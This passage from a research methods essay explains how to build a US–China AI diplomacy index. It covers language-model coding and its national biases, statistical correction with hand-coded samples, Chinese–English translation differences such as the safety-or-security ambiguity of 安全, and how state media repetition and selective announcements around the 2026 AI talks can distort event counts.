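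| Field | What it records | F1, single prompt | F1, separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Cooperation or conflict, verbal or material, or neither | 0.657 | 0.891 |
| Stage | How far the policy has advanced | 0.639 | 0.934 |
| Motivation | The reason the government gives | 0.596 | 0.771 |
| Domain | The policy area, such as trade or security | 0.709 | 0.959 |
| Scope | Unilateral, bilateral or multilateral | 0.763 | 0.881 |
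| Actor level | For example, head of state or ministry | 0.649 | 0.938 |
| State represented | The actor's country | 0.885 | 0.964 |

These results suggest that a poor score can come from the procedure as much as from the model. But asking a model to reason in steps doesn't always help. He and colleagues found that it lowered the average score on the 15 PLOVER categories from 0.633 to 0.477. Their models were small and had to give the reasoning and the label in one answer, and either of these could explain the difference.

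The stage field is the most useful for studying signals. Its five values are pure intention, preliminary planning, imminent action, ongoing and completed. A signal usually becomes more costly as the policy advances through these stages.

The attitude field can't show how far a policy has advanced, because "material conflict" includes both measures a government has adopted and measures it is still advancing. The remote-access chip rule would be coded as material conflict both when the US government filed it and when it took effect. Recording the stage as well would show the rule moving from imminent to ongoing.

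Recording stages also helps researchers see which promises governments keep. The November round of AI talks was an imminent action when the two governments promised it, because it had a date, but a coder can't mark it completed without confirmation that it took place. An index without stages would count the promise in both governments' favor without showing whether they kept it. With enough such cases, a researcher could calculate what share of its announcements each government carried out within six months, which would give its rival some idea of how far to believe the next one.

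In the Five Eyes texts from 2017 to 2024, 45.9% of American policy statements and actions towards China were pure intention, and 48.9% were ongoing or completed. For New Zealand, 69.1% were ongoing or completed. Giving every American statement the same weight as a completed measure would therefore make the United States look far more active than it was.

The dataset can't itself serve as a US–China index because it contains no Chinese government texts and ends before the 2026 talks. The article doesn't name the language model, so nobody could repeat the coding from the article alone.

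### Models that favour one country

A model that favours one of the two governments could distort a directed index. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models a neutral description of a historical event and two countries' accounts of it. The models could choose either account, call both equally correct, or reject both. The table shows the results for 14 events involving the United States and China, with each question asked three times.

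| Model | Chose US account | Chose Chinese account | Both equally correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

A model's country of origin was a poor guide to its preferences, since the Russian model strongly favoured American accounts and the Chinese model slightly favoured them. Telling the models to be unbiased made little difference. With that instruction, GPT-4o mini chose the American account 83% of the time, slightly more often than without it. But when the researchers told it to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account 95% of the time. A coding prompt should therefore not give the model a national identity.

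The evidence for bias in coding is indirect. It covers only 14 events, and it concerns whose account of an old dispute is correct, which is a different judgment from whether a statement is hostile. A researcher can test for bias directly by replacing the countries' names with "Country A" and "Country B" and coding the texts again. If the model codes American statements as more hostile without the names, it was probably treating the United States leniently. A text may still reveal its origin through phrases such as "small circles", so the test could miss some bias.

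*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese model might therefore refuse to code some statements. Researchers should record refusals as missing, not as neutral, and have people code those texts.

### State media in the training data

One likely source of national bias in language models is their training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.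 Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material.

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers gave Llama 2 further training on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripting itself mattered.

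Waight and colleagues then asked commercial models the same political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. All the newer models the team later tested also gave more favourable answers in Chinese. These results are a reason to try the codebook in both languages and compare the labels, although they don't show that a model would miss a hostile Chinese statement.

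*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts pages from state media's own websites in large collections of web text. Government-controlled outlets accounted for 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase occurred because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect training data. State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of all English pages in the collections in 2025.

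State media can also influence a model while it codes. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media, the models' answers about territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. English articles for foreign readers had the strongest effect. A researcher should therefore turn off web search during coding, so that each label depends only on the codebook, the statement and what the model learned in training.

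### Correcting the estimate with a hand-coded sample

Even a fairly accurate model can produce a false finding if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose 24% of statements are hostile both in ordinary weeks and in the weeks after a threat, but the model overstates that share by 6 percentage points in ordinary weeks and by 12 after a threat, perhaps because officials keep quoting the threat. Its labels would show hostility rising from 30% to 36% after a threat, although the true share had not changed.

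Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated analyses with labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that even the best models tested led to a wrong statistical conclusion about one time in three. The risk was no lower on easier tasks, where human coders agreed closely.

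The solution is to have people code a random sample, measure the model's average error there, and subtract it from the estimate for the full set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

corrected average = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ].

Here f is the model's label, with 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. The first sum covers the N texts that only the model has coded. The second covers the n texts that people have coded too, and Yᵢ is the human label. The 95% margin of error is

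1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N),

where s² is the variance of the model's errors in the hand-coded sample and v² is the variance of its labels.

Suppose a researcher has 2,200 statements and human coders label a random sample of 200. The model labels 30% of the other 2,000 as hostile. In the sample, it labels 60 statements as hostile, while the human coders label 48. The model wrongly labels 14 as hostile and misses 2, so it is 92% accurate.

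The average error is (14 − 2)/200 = 0.06, and the corrected share is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. The variance of the errors is 16/200 − 0.06² = 0.0764, and the variance of the labels is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0764/200 + 0.21/2000), or about 4.3 points.

| Method | Share hostile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | 28% to 32% |
| Hand-coded sample alone | 24% | 18% to 30% |
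| Corrected estimate | 24% | 20% to 28% |

The model alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval ignores the model's bias. Without the model, people would have to code about 375 statements to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The benefit depends on the model's accuracy. With 32 errors in the sample instead of 16, and the same average error, the margin would be 5.8 points, hardly better than the 5.9 from hand coding alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting the weight of the model's labels so that poor labels count for less.

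To compare ordinary weeks with weeks after a threat, the researcher needs hand-coded texts from both periods and must correct each separately. Design-based supervised learning, the method Egami and colleagues developed, makes this easier by correcting each text's value before any analysis:

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g).

Here g is the predicted label, Y is the human label, R is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the text's chance of entering the sample. A text that nobody checked keeps its predicted label. Suppose people check one text in ten and find that a statement labelled hostile (g = 1) is not hostile (Y = 0). Its corrected value is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. This makes no sense as a score for one statement, but it offsets similar errors in the unchecked texts, so averages and regressions are accurate when the sample is large enough.

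The sampling rate can vary, which is useful for rare events. People could read every statement that the model labels as a threat (π = 1) and one in twenty of the rest (π = 0.05). Each text must have a known chance of selection above zero, so a researcher can't just pick texts that look interesting.

Two hundred hand-coded statements can correct an average over many weeks, or the estimated difference between ordinary weeks and weeks after a threat. They are too few to correct every point in a weekly series, because they amount to about 1.5 a week over the 131 weeks from the Geneva talks to the Shenzhen meeting.

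These methods also assume the human labels are correct. If American coders tend to see Chinese statements as more hostile than Chinese coders do, a sample coded only by Americans would build that tendency into the corrected estimate. A team with coders from both countries could at least measure the difference.

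## Handling Chinese and English texts

Coders from the two countries may disagree only because they read different texts. The Chinese government publishes official English versions of most of its foreign policy statements, and these often differ from the Chinese. A researcher must choose whether to score the official English, a machine translation of the Chinese, or the Chinese itself. This choice can make Beijing look friendlier or more hostile before coding begins.

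### Which text to score

| Text | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Official English version | The Chinese government chose the wording for foreign readers | It can omit or soften parts of the Chinese, and some statements have no English version |
| Machine translation | It covers every statement in full, and coders need only English | Its errors affect only the Chinese texts, and an update to the software can change the scores |
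| Chinese original | It has no translation errors, and ambiguous words stay visible | Coders must read Chinese, and their codes may not match those for English texts |

People can apply one codebook to texts in several languages fairly easily (Lucas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2015, *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Comparative Politics*). Software used to need a separate dictionary or set of training examples for each language. Language models have removed most of that work, because the same prompt can handle both Chinese and English. However, Waight and colleagues found that models' political answers were more favourable to China's government in Chinese, so models may also apply the same prompt differently in each language.

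Scoring each government's statements in its own language is probably best for the main index. The US government employs people who read Chinese, so the Chinese text is part of what Beijing conveys to it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators at a confirmation hearing in January 2025 that Beijing's English translations were "never right" and that analysts should go back to the Chinese, according to MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*. The official English is still worth storing in a separate field, because it records what Beijing wanted foreigners to read.

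### What changes in the official English

Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation?* summarises a 2022 study in the journal *Foreign Policy Analysis* that measured how often the Chinese and English versions differ. Mokry compared selected passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019, covering the government's world view, its foreign policy goals and its means of pursuing them.

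The study sorted the differences into three kinds. A minor difference leaves the meaning intact, as when "international situation" becomes "world". A difference in degree makes the same point more or less strongly. For example, the Chinese version of the report to the Communist Party's 19th Congress uses "push forward the establishment" of a community of shared future for mankind, while the English version uses "build". A substantive difference changes the meaning. The Chinese version of a 2019 policy paper put the United Nations at the core of the "current" global governance system, but the English version left out "current", which removed the hint that the system might change.

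More than half of the documents differed in some way between their Chinese and English versions, and almost half contained at least one difference in degree or substance. Mokry judged that 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences in degree altered the intentions that China signalled. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version expressed more ambitions that conflicted with existing international norms. For example, the Chinese version of the report to the 19th Congress described plans to accelerate the transformation of global governance, while the English version said the government had encouraged its evolution. An index built from official English texts would therefore tend to make China look more content with the existing order than one built from the Chinese texts.

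The size of this effect depends on the type of document. Party congress reports had three differences in degree on average, while most policy papers, and most domestic speeches by Xi and the foreign ministers, had no differences. An AI index would rely mainly on readouts and press briefings, so Mokry's percentages may not apply to it. There is some reason to expect differences in those texts too, since *'Translators and traitors'* (Bell 2022) warns that the foreign ministry's translations vary in quality and often paraphrase what leaders and spokespersons said.

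Substantive differences became more common until 2014, then less common until 2017, and increased sharply in 2019. A researcher who scored only the English texts could mistake a change in translation practice for a change in foreign policy.

### How GDELT and POLECAT handle Chinese news

GDELT translates foreign-language news into English and then extracts events from the translation. *GDELT Translingual*, by the GDELT Project, describes the original system. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the software first has to divide the text into words, and it can make mistakes. If it split 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) into 人工 (artificial) and 智能 (intelligent), a later search for the full term could miss it. The GDELT Project told users to expect such errors in Chinese.

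GDELT's quick first pass uses only the most common translations of each word. A second pass improves the grammar and rewrites some phrases into wording that the event coder can recognise. This helps the coder find events, but it could also make a vague sentence read as a definite act. A third, more accurate pass used full translation models for Czech, Estonian, French, German, Russian and Spanish, but GDELT had no such model for Chinese.

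The system must finish each batch within 15 minutes, so it lowers the quality of translation when there is a lot of news. That could make Chinese records less reliable during a summit, when they matter most to the index. The early models also had trouble with places that rarely appeared in a language's news, according to the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*. A Chinese report on a data centre in a small American town could cause the same problem.

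However, translation is probably not GDELT's main weakness. In Hong and colleagues' audit, event types were almost as accurate for non-English articles as for English ones. That comparison combines many languages, so the gap for Chinese could be wider.

GDELT Project's *Translingual 2.0 Now Online* announced a replacement translation system that handles 109 languages and dialects and takes a new approach to scripts without spaces. GDELT planned to move its datasets to the new system one at a time, and it is unclear whether the event database has moved. A researcher should check this before comparing Chinese records from different years, because better translation could change how many events the software finds.

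POLECAT's event classifiers are built on a model trained on English text, so its articles in other languages almost certainly need translation first. Such a model should handle translated text better than a dictionary would because, as Halterman and colleagues explain, machine translation often produces literally correct words that a native speaker wouldn't choose, and a dictionary is unlikely to list them.

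### Tests of machine translation

The best-known early test involving Chinese is cautionary. Lucas and colleagues collected thousands of Chinese and Arabic social media posts from June 2013 about Edward Snowden, the former US government employee who disclosed secret surveillance programmes. They translated the posts with Google Translate and used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to compare what people were discussing.

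Google Translate often turned Snowden's surname into "Snowdon" in the Chinese posts but never in the Arabic ones. The model put "Snowdon" in a separate topic, and a reader could have concluded that Chinese users were discussing something that Arabic users ignored. The team solved this by including each post's original language in the model, so that the words for a topic could vary by language. Both spellings then appeared in one topic, which was about equally common in both languages.

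Lucas and colleagues translated both languages into English partly so that both would go through the same process. But in a US–China corpus in English, only the Chinese texts are translations, so the main difference Wordfish finds might be between translated and untranslated English.

de Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher (2018), in *No Longer Lost in Translation*, ran a larger test on debates in the European Parliament. They used Google Translate to put Danish, German, Spanish, French and Polish transcripts into English, and compared the results with the Parliament's official English. For each of 11,469 pairs of documents, they calculated the cosine similarity of the word counts, which is 1 when the counts are identical and 0 when the documents share no words. The average was 0.92. Topic models also gave similar results for the two sets of translations, with an average correlation of 0.80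 between the topics assigned to each pair.

These results are encouraging for research on what texts are about, but they are less informative about measuring hostility. De Vries and colleagues note that words can gain or lose emotional content in translation. Such errors have little effect on document scores if they are random, but the team did not know whether they were. The test also left out Chinese, which differs from English much more than any of the five languages tested.

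The software in both studies is now badly out of date. De Vries and colleagues translated their texts in 2016, just before Google Translate adopted neural networks. Google has since added its Gemini language model to the service, including for Chinese, and advertises its handling of idioms. Cost is also no longer much of an obstacle. GDELT Project's *Reaching Nearly 3M Global TV News Broadcasts*, from February 2026, reports that Gemini translated almost three million broadcasts for about $74,600, or 2.5 cents each.

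Neither announcement measures accuracy on diplomatic language. Mokry's study offers a little direct evidence, because it also ran the Chinese statements through Google Translate and DeepL. Both tools' translations revealed every difference in degree that Mokry had found. Google Translate also revealed 94.7% of the substantive differences, and DeepL 97.4%. Both missed a case in which the Chinese called China a "great power" and the official English called it a "country". Machine translation can therefore help a reader without Chinese find passages where the official English departs from the original. Tests of whether the models of 2026 would code a statement the same way in both languages are hard to find.

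### Why a good translation can still distort a score

Suppose two translations of a statement each contain 100 words, with no word repeated, and differ in only one word. Their cosine similarity is 99/100, or 0.99, but a coder could still label them differently if that word is "warns" in one and "notes" in the other. Chinese diplomatic language can lead to such differences in several ways.

On a call with Rubio in January 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi used the idiom 好自为之 (*hao zi wei zhi*). The official English translation was "act accordingly", which sounds almost neutral, but the idiom is closer to "behave yourself", which a coder might reasonably record as a warning. Translation can also make a neutral term sound negative. 宣传 can mean "publicity" or "propaganda", and Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China's translated foreign affairs discourse* notes that the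 Chinese government used to write "propaganda" in English without intending the negative connotation. A sentiment dictionary would probably penalise "propaganda" but not "publicity".

**Hedges.** In Chinese headlines, 或将 means that something may happen. A translation that drops it turns a possible chip ban into a definite one.

Chinese verbs don't change form to show tense, so the reader often relies on context to tell whether a government has restricted exports or is about to. An English translator has to pick one, and that choice can determine whether the event counts as a threat or a sanction in PLOVER.

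Chinese sentences often omit the subject. For example, 不应搞封闭排他的"小圈子" literally means "should not form closed and exclusive 'small circles'". A translator could write "nobody should form", which states a general principle, or "the United States should not form", which criticises a particular government. Only the second translation gives a directed dataset a clear recipient.

Individual choices like these have affected policy analysis. CSIS's *Translation Matters* argues that the translation of one Chinese phrase critically affected the conclusions of a 2020 State Department paper on China, and recommends that experts routinely check each other's translations. Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* describes a similar dispute over a speech by Xi. Researchers objected to a warlike reading because Xi was referring to ideological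 and systemic tensions with the West, not armed conflict.

### 安全: safety or security

The most important ambiguous word for an AI index is 安全 (*anquan*), which can mean "safety" or "security". In English-language AI policy, "safety" usually means preventing accidents, misuse and loss of human control, while "security" usually means protecting models from theft and attack, or protecting the country. The distinction matters enough that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

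In its headline, the Hong Kong Economic Journal described the subject of the planned Shenzhen talks as AI安全. A translator could render this as "AI safety", which suggests technical cooperation, or "AI security", which could include hacking and export controls. Conversely, a Chinese translation of an American statement can merge these two subjects even when the speaker kept them apart.

The choice can also change how a coder classifies the act. In an invented example, a Chinese official says: "中方将采取必要措施，维护人工智能安全。" China's commerce ministry often promises "necessary measures" (必要措施) when it warns of retaliation.

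| | "Safety" | "Security" |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "China will take the necessary measures to maintain AI safety." | "China will take the necessary measures to safeguard its AI security." |
| Likely interpretation | A plan to regulate dangerous AI | A warning of retaliation |
| CAMEO category | 01 Make public statement | 13 Threaten |
| PLOVER category | Dropped | THREATEN |
| Goldstein-type weight | 0.0 | −4.4 |

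Both translations are defensible if the sentence stands alone. The translator also has to choose whether to add "its", as the second translation does, because Chinese often leaves out possessives. If this statement were added to the earlier invented week, which totaled +2, the first translation would leave the total unchanged, while the second would lower it to −2.4, so the choice of one word would determine whether the week looked cooperative or hostile.

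A codebook can use the surrounding words to settle whether 安全 means safety or security in some cases. 国家安全 is always "national security" and 网络安全 is "cybersecurity". If the passage mentions accidents or human control, 安全 probably means safety, and if it mentions theft, attacks or foreign restrictions, it probably means security. If the passage has no such clue, the coder should record the meaning as undetermined. A researcher who uses machine translation can instruct the model to leave 安全 in Chinese characters so that the translation doesn't hide the ambiguity. Calculating the index twice, counting every undetermined case first as safety and then as security, shows how much the ambiguity affects the result.

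### The parallel-text test

To find out whether translation distorts the index, a researcher can code the same statements in both languages. A random sample of about 300 Chinese statements on AI, drawn from every genre and period in the corpus, would be a reasonable start. Each statement needs three versions: the original Chinese, the official English and a machine translation. Mokry's replication data, which pair official statements with the differences between their versions, would suit a pilot.

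The coders should be bilingual, and none should see more than one version of the same statement. Each should code some texts in each language, because if the Chinese coders read only Chinese and the American coders only English, the test couldn't separate the effect of language from the effect of nationality. A second coder should also code some of the Chinese texts in Chinese, to measure how often coders disagree when both read the original.

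The table gives invented results for the Chinese originals and their official English versions.

| Code in Chinese | Hostile in English | Neutral in English | Cooperative in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 72 | 14 | 4 | 90 |
| Neutral | 4 | 82 | 14 | 100 |
| Cooperative | 0 | 6 | 104 | 110 |
| Total | 76 | 102 | 122 | 300 |

The codes match for 258 of the 300 statements, or 86%. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is (0.86 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or 0.79. Many researchers would accept this level of agreement and use the English texts.

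But the English is friendlier in 32 of the 42 disagreements and more hostile in 10. If translation were equally likely to move a code in either direction, the difference between these counts would typically be about √42, or 6.5. The actual difference of 22 is 3.4 times as large, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

Hostile statements are scored −1, neutral ones 0 and cooperative ones +1. The average is +0.07 in the Chinese and +0.15 in the official English, which makes China look 0.09 points friendlier (calculated before rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.13). Scoring the machine translation too helps to explain the gap. If its average is close to that of the Chinese, the official translators probably softened the text. If its average is close to that of the official English, the cause is more likely to be something lost in any translation, such as the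 force of an idiom.

If the official English versions of Chinese statements were always too friendly by the same amount, this would do little harm to comparisons of Chinese statements from one month to the next, but it would distort any comparison of China's level of hostility with America's. A bias that changes after threats is worse, as it is with a language model's errors. If officials took more care with foreign readers during a dispute, the official English might be 0.03 points too friendly in ordinary weeks and 0.12 points too friendly in the weeks after an American threat. Chinese statements would then seem to become 0.09 points friendlier after a threat, even if the Chinese originals had not changed in tone.

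The researcher should therefore measure the lean separately for the two kinds of week. With 150 statements from each, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.09, so the test could easily miss a change of that size. With 600 from each, it would fall to about 0.05. If there are too few statements for that, scoring the Chinese text directly is safer than trying to correct the English text.

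American statements need the same test in reverse if any part of the project scores them in Chinese. The sample should include texts from after September 2026, when Washington began using "super intelligence" to mean AI, because a translator could translate the new term as either 超级智能 (super intelligence) or 人工智能 (artificial intelligence).

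## Allowing for propaganda and selective reporting

Governments choose what to announce, how often to repeat it and which audience to address, and some reports describe events that never happened. These problems can distort an index in different ways, even when the translation is perfect.

| Problem | How it shows in a series | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| State media repeat a line | Many similar records from one sender, often spread over several days | Where the text first appeared |
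| A government announces only what suits it | One government's series moves while the other's stays silent | Both governments' accounts of the same meeting |
| Leaders bluster for a home audience | Hostile words increase but no hostile deeds follow | Whether statements to foreigners harden too |
| Somebody fabricates an event | A large jump that leads to nothing | Whether either government published a text |

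### How one article becomes several records

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. Global Times, a tabloid under People's Daily, replied with *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in which a Chinese expert called such rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". The article appeared on People's Daily Online on 14 September. Three days later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik ran much the same text under the title *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Within an hour, ChinaTechNews posted an unsigned summary, *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026).

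A researcher who kept only events reported in at least two countries would keep this one, even though all the reports came from one newsroom. Software might well code it as China criticising the United States on two or three separate days.

Copies can also carry the wrong date. On 24 April 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "technological coercion" over AI. China Daily's Hong Kong site published Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) that afternoon, but another Chinese site dated its copy 26 April. A filter that keeps one record per day would keep both. Time zones can also give one event two dates. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) dates Trump's complaint about "very negative forces" to Sunday 13 September, but a Reuters report printed in Singapore gives the 14th.

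Commercial media repeat stories too. ChinaTechNews ran at least three articles on the September agreement, all from other outlets: *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. When a hundred commercial outlets print a wire story, their editors probably all thought it was news, whereas a hundred state outlets printing the same commentary may all be following one instruction. The repetition doesn't make the original statement friendlier or more hostile in either case.

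The number of outlets reporting an event should affect a researcher's confidence that it happened, not the event's score. Extra reports make an error less likely only if the reporters worked independently, so four websites carrying one reporter's article count as one report. To count independent reports, a researcher has to group outlets by owner and trace each text to its origin. Matching the wording helps but can miss a shared source. For example, the Associated Press and Global Times translated the same sentence from a Chinese spokesperson differently.

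Each event then gets one record, based on the most authoritative text. Headlines are a poor guide to authority. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the "Cold War" charge to Beijing, but *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) traces it to a Global Times editorial, which has no rank in Godwin and Miller's scheme.

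### What each government announced in May 2026

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, sources in his administration told Reuters they hoped to use the summit to launch a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were in touch about arrangements for the visit, according to an account from Fudan University.

After the summit, the governments swapped roles. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, dated 17 May, lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, new boards for trade and investment, and Chinese promises on rare earths, but does not mention AI. Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announced that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press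 Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), shows that he was answering a question from the state broadcaster CCTV, so the ministry may have wanted it asked.

The Americans had already discussed the subject publicly. Geopolitechs prints two interviews from around the time of the summit. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails, that it was hard to agree on them while competing, and that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026), an AFP report, describes Guo as confirming what Bessent had already said.

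The next table applies Schrodt's weights to different choices of source.

| Texts collected | US score | China score | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House fact sheet only | No record | No record | The leaders did not discuss AI |
| Fact sheet and Guo's briefing | No record | +4.0 | Only China wanted talks |
| Trump's interview and Guo's briefing | +1.0 | +4.0 | Washington was lukewarm |
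| Bessent's interview and Guo's briefing | +4.0 | +4.0 | Both governments wanted talks |
| Fact sheet and six published versions of Guo's answer | No record | +24.0 | China was courting an indifferent Washington |

The six versions are the ministry's transcript, the AFP report, CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and three copies of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) on different Chinese sites. One site dated its copy 20 May.

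The fourth row is the fairest because a researcher who collects only formal texts will miss what an administration prefers to announce on television. The corpus should therefore include interviews with leaders and cabinet members and have a field for where they spoke.

The White House's silence on an AI dialogue doesn't prove that it was reluctant. Its fact sheet has the subtitle "Delivering for American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and that audience would not have had much interest in one. The fact sheet also left out Taiwan, which reportedly featured prominently in the private talks, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*. China was also selective, as its main readout did not name rare earths, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

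Comparing the two governments' texts over a longer period can show how much each leaves out. Suppose American texts record 12 cooperative steps on AI, Chinese texts record 20, and 10 appear in both. If the governments decide independently what to announce, the estimated total is 12 × 20/10 = 24. The United States would then have announced half of the steps and China 83%. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. But both governments tend to announce the big steps and may agree to hide others, so the true total is probably higher.

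News reports can fill some of these gaps. For example, the AFP report mentions that Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent tool. This Chinese action on AI itself is missing from the fifteen-row table.

### Harsh words before the September agreement

The agreement of 25 September followed a public quarrel. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. China's Ministry of Commerce disputed the charge the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September.

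Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that on the 13th a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back other countries. On the 14th Guo told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The same day, Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and a "SICK conspiracy", and said only China was happy about it, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Six days later, Bessent and He Lifeng held their AI talks.

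Most of the hostile language in the week before the talks did not pass between the two governments, but a program that counted all of it would record a sharp deterioration.

| Statement | Sender | Target | Signal to the other government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation advisory | US agencies | Chinese companies | Yes, if companies count as recipients |
| Reply to the advisory | Chinese commerce ministry | US government | Yes |
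| Call for chip limits | Amodei | China | No |
| "Certain nations" essay | Chinese security official | United States, unnamed | Yes |
| "Fearmongering" | Chinese foreign ministry | Amodei | Doubtful |
| "Cold War playbook" | Global Times | Amodei and Washington | No |
| "SICK conspiracy" | Trump | American critics of AI | No |

Later summaries blurred these targets. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump said the conspiracy was intended to give China an advantage. In the post that the Associated Press quoted, Trump said China was pleased, not that China was responsible. A coder working from the summary might record an American accusation against Beijing that Trump did not make.

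Chinese media may find companies a convenient target, because an attack on Anthropic doesn't insult the officials Beijing is negotiating with. In May, eleven days after Guo announced the dialogue, an official Chinese newspaper also attacked a policy paper that Anthropic had published during the summit. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026) complained that the company had advised Washington to get tougher when it should have been advocating dialogue. A sentiment dictionary would score the article as hostile, even though it defended the talks.

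Even the signals the governments did send each other became harsher before both agreements. The "technological coercion" statement came 20 days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. Each side may have been seeking better terms before a negotiation, or trying to avoid being called soft at home. Journalists also ask more questions about AI when a summit is near, which gives spokespersons more chances to complain.

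The talks produced an agreement within two weeks of the harsh language of mid-September, so that language was not a sign that they would fail. These two episodes also don't show that harsh words produce agreements, since they stand out only because an agreement followed.

### Whether tough talk predicts tough action

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested how the Chinese public reacts to official rhetoric in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). They ran two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. In one they described a hypothetical crisis, and in the other they reminded people of selected real events. Different respondents read different versions of what the government had said and done, then rated its performance.

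Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. This suggests that an explicit threat constrains a government even without elections. But respondents approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not act on. They also approved more of restraint when the government justified it by promising future success.

These results are a good reason to divide PLOVER's THREATEN category into specific and vague threats. "If this rule takes effect, we will ban gallium exports" states an act and a condition, so the public can see whether the government keeps its word. "China will take necessary measures" commits Beijing to almost nothing. An index should give the first threat more weight because backing down from it would do more damage to the government's credibility.

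The experiments were about territory, and Chinese citizens may care much less about chip licences. It would also take more than disapproval in a survey to change Xi's decisions. I expect both effects to be weaker for AI, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Frances Yaping Wang's *Barking Without Biting* (2021) argues that a harsh media campaign can substitute for action. When the public wants a tougher policy than the leadership does, state media may attack the foreign country so that people feel heard while the government stays moderate. On this account, harsh coverage of American chip controls could mean that Beijing had decided not to retaliate.

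Chan and Zhong built their Policy Change Index on the opposite assumption, that propaganda is informative because the Party controls it. A Chinese editor can't change the line of People's Daily alone, so a change on its front page probably reflects a decision by the leadership. The warnings China issued before it invaded Vietnam, which Godwin and Miller studied, support this argument.

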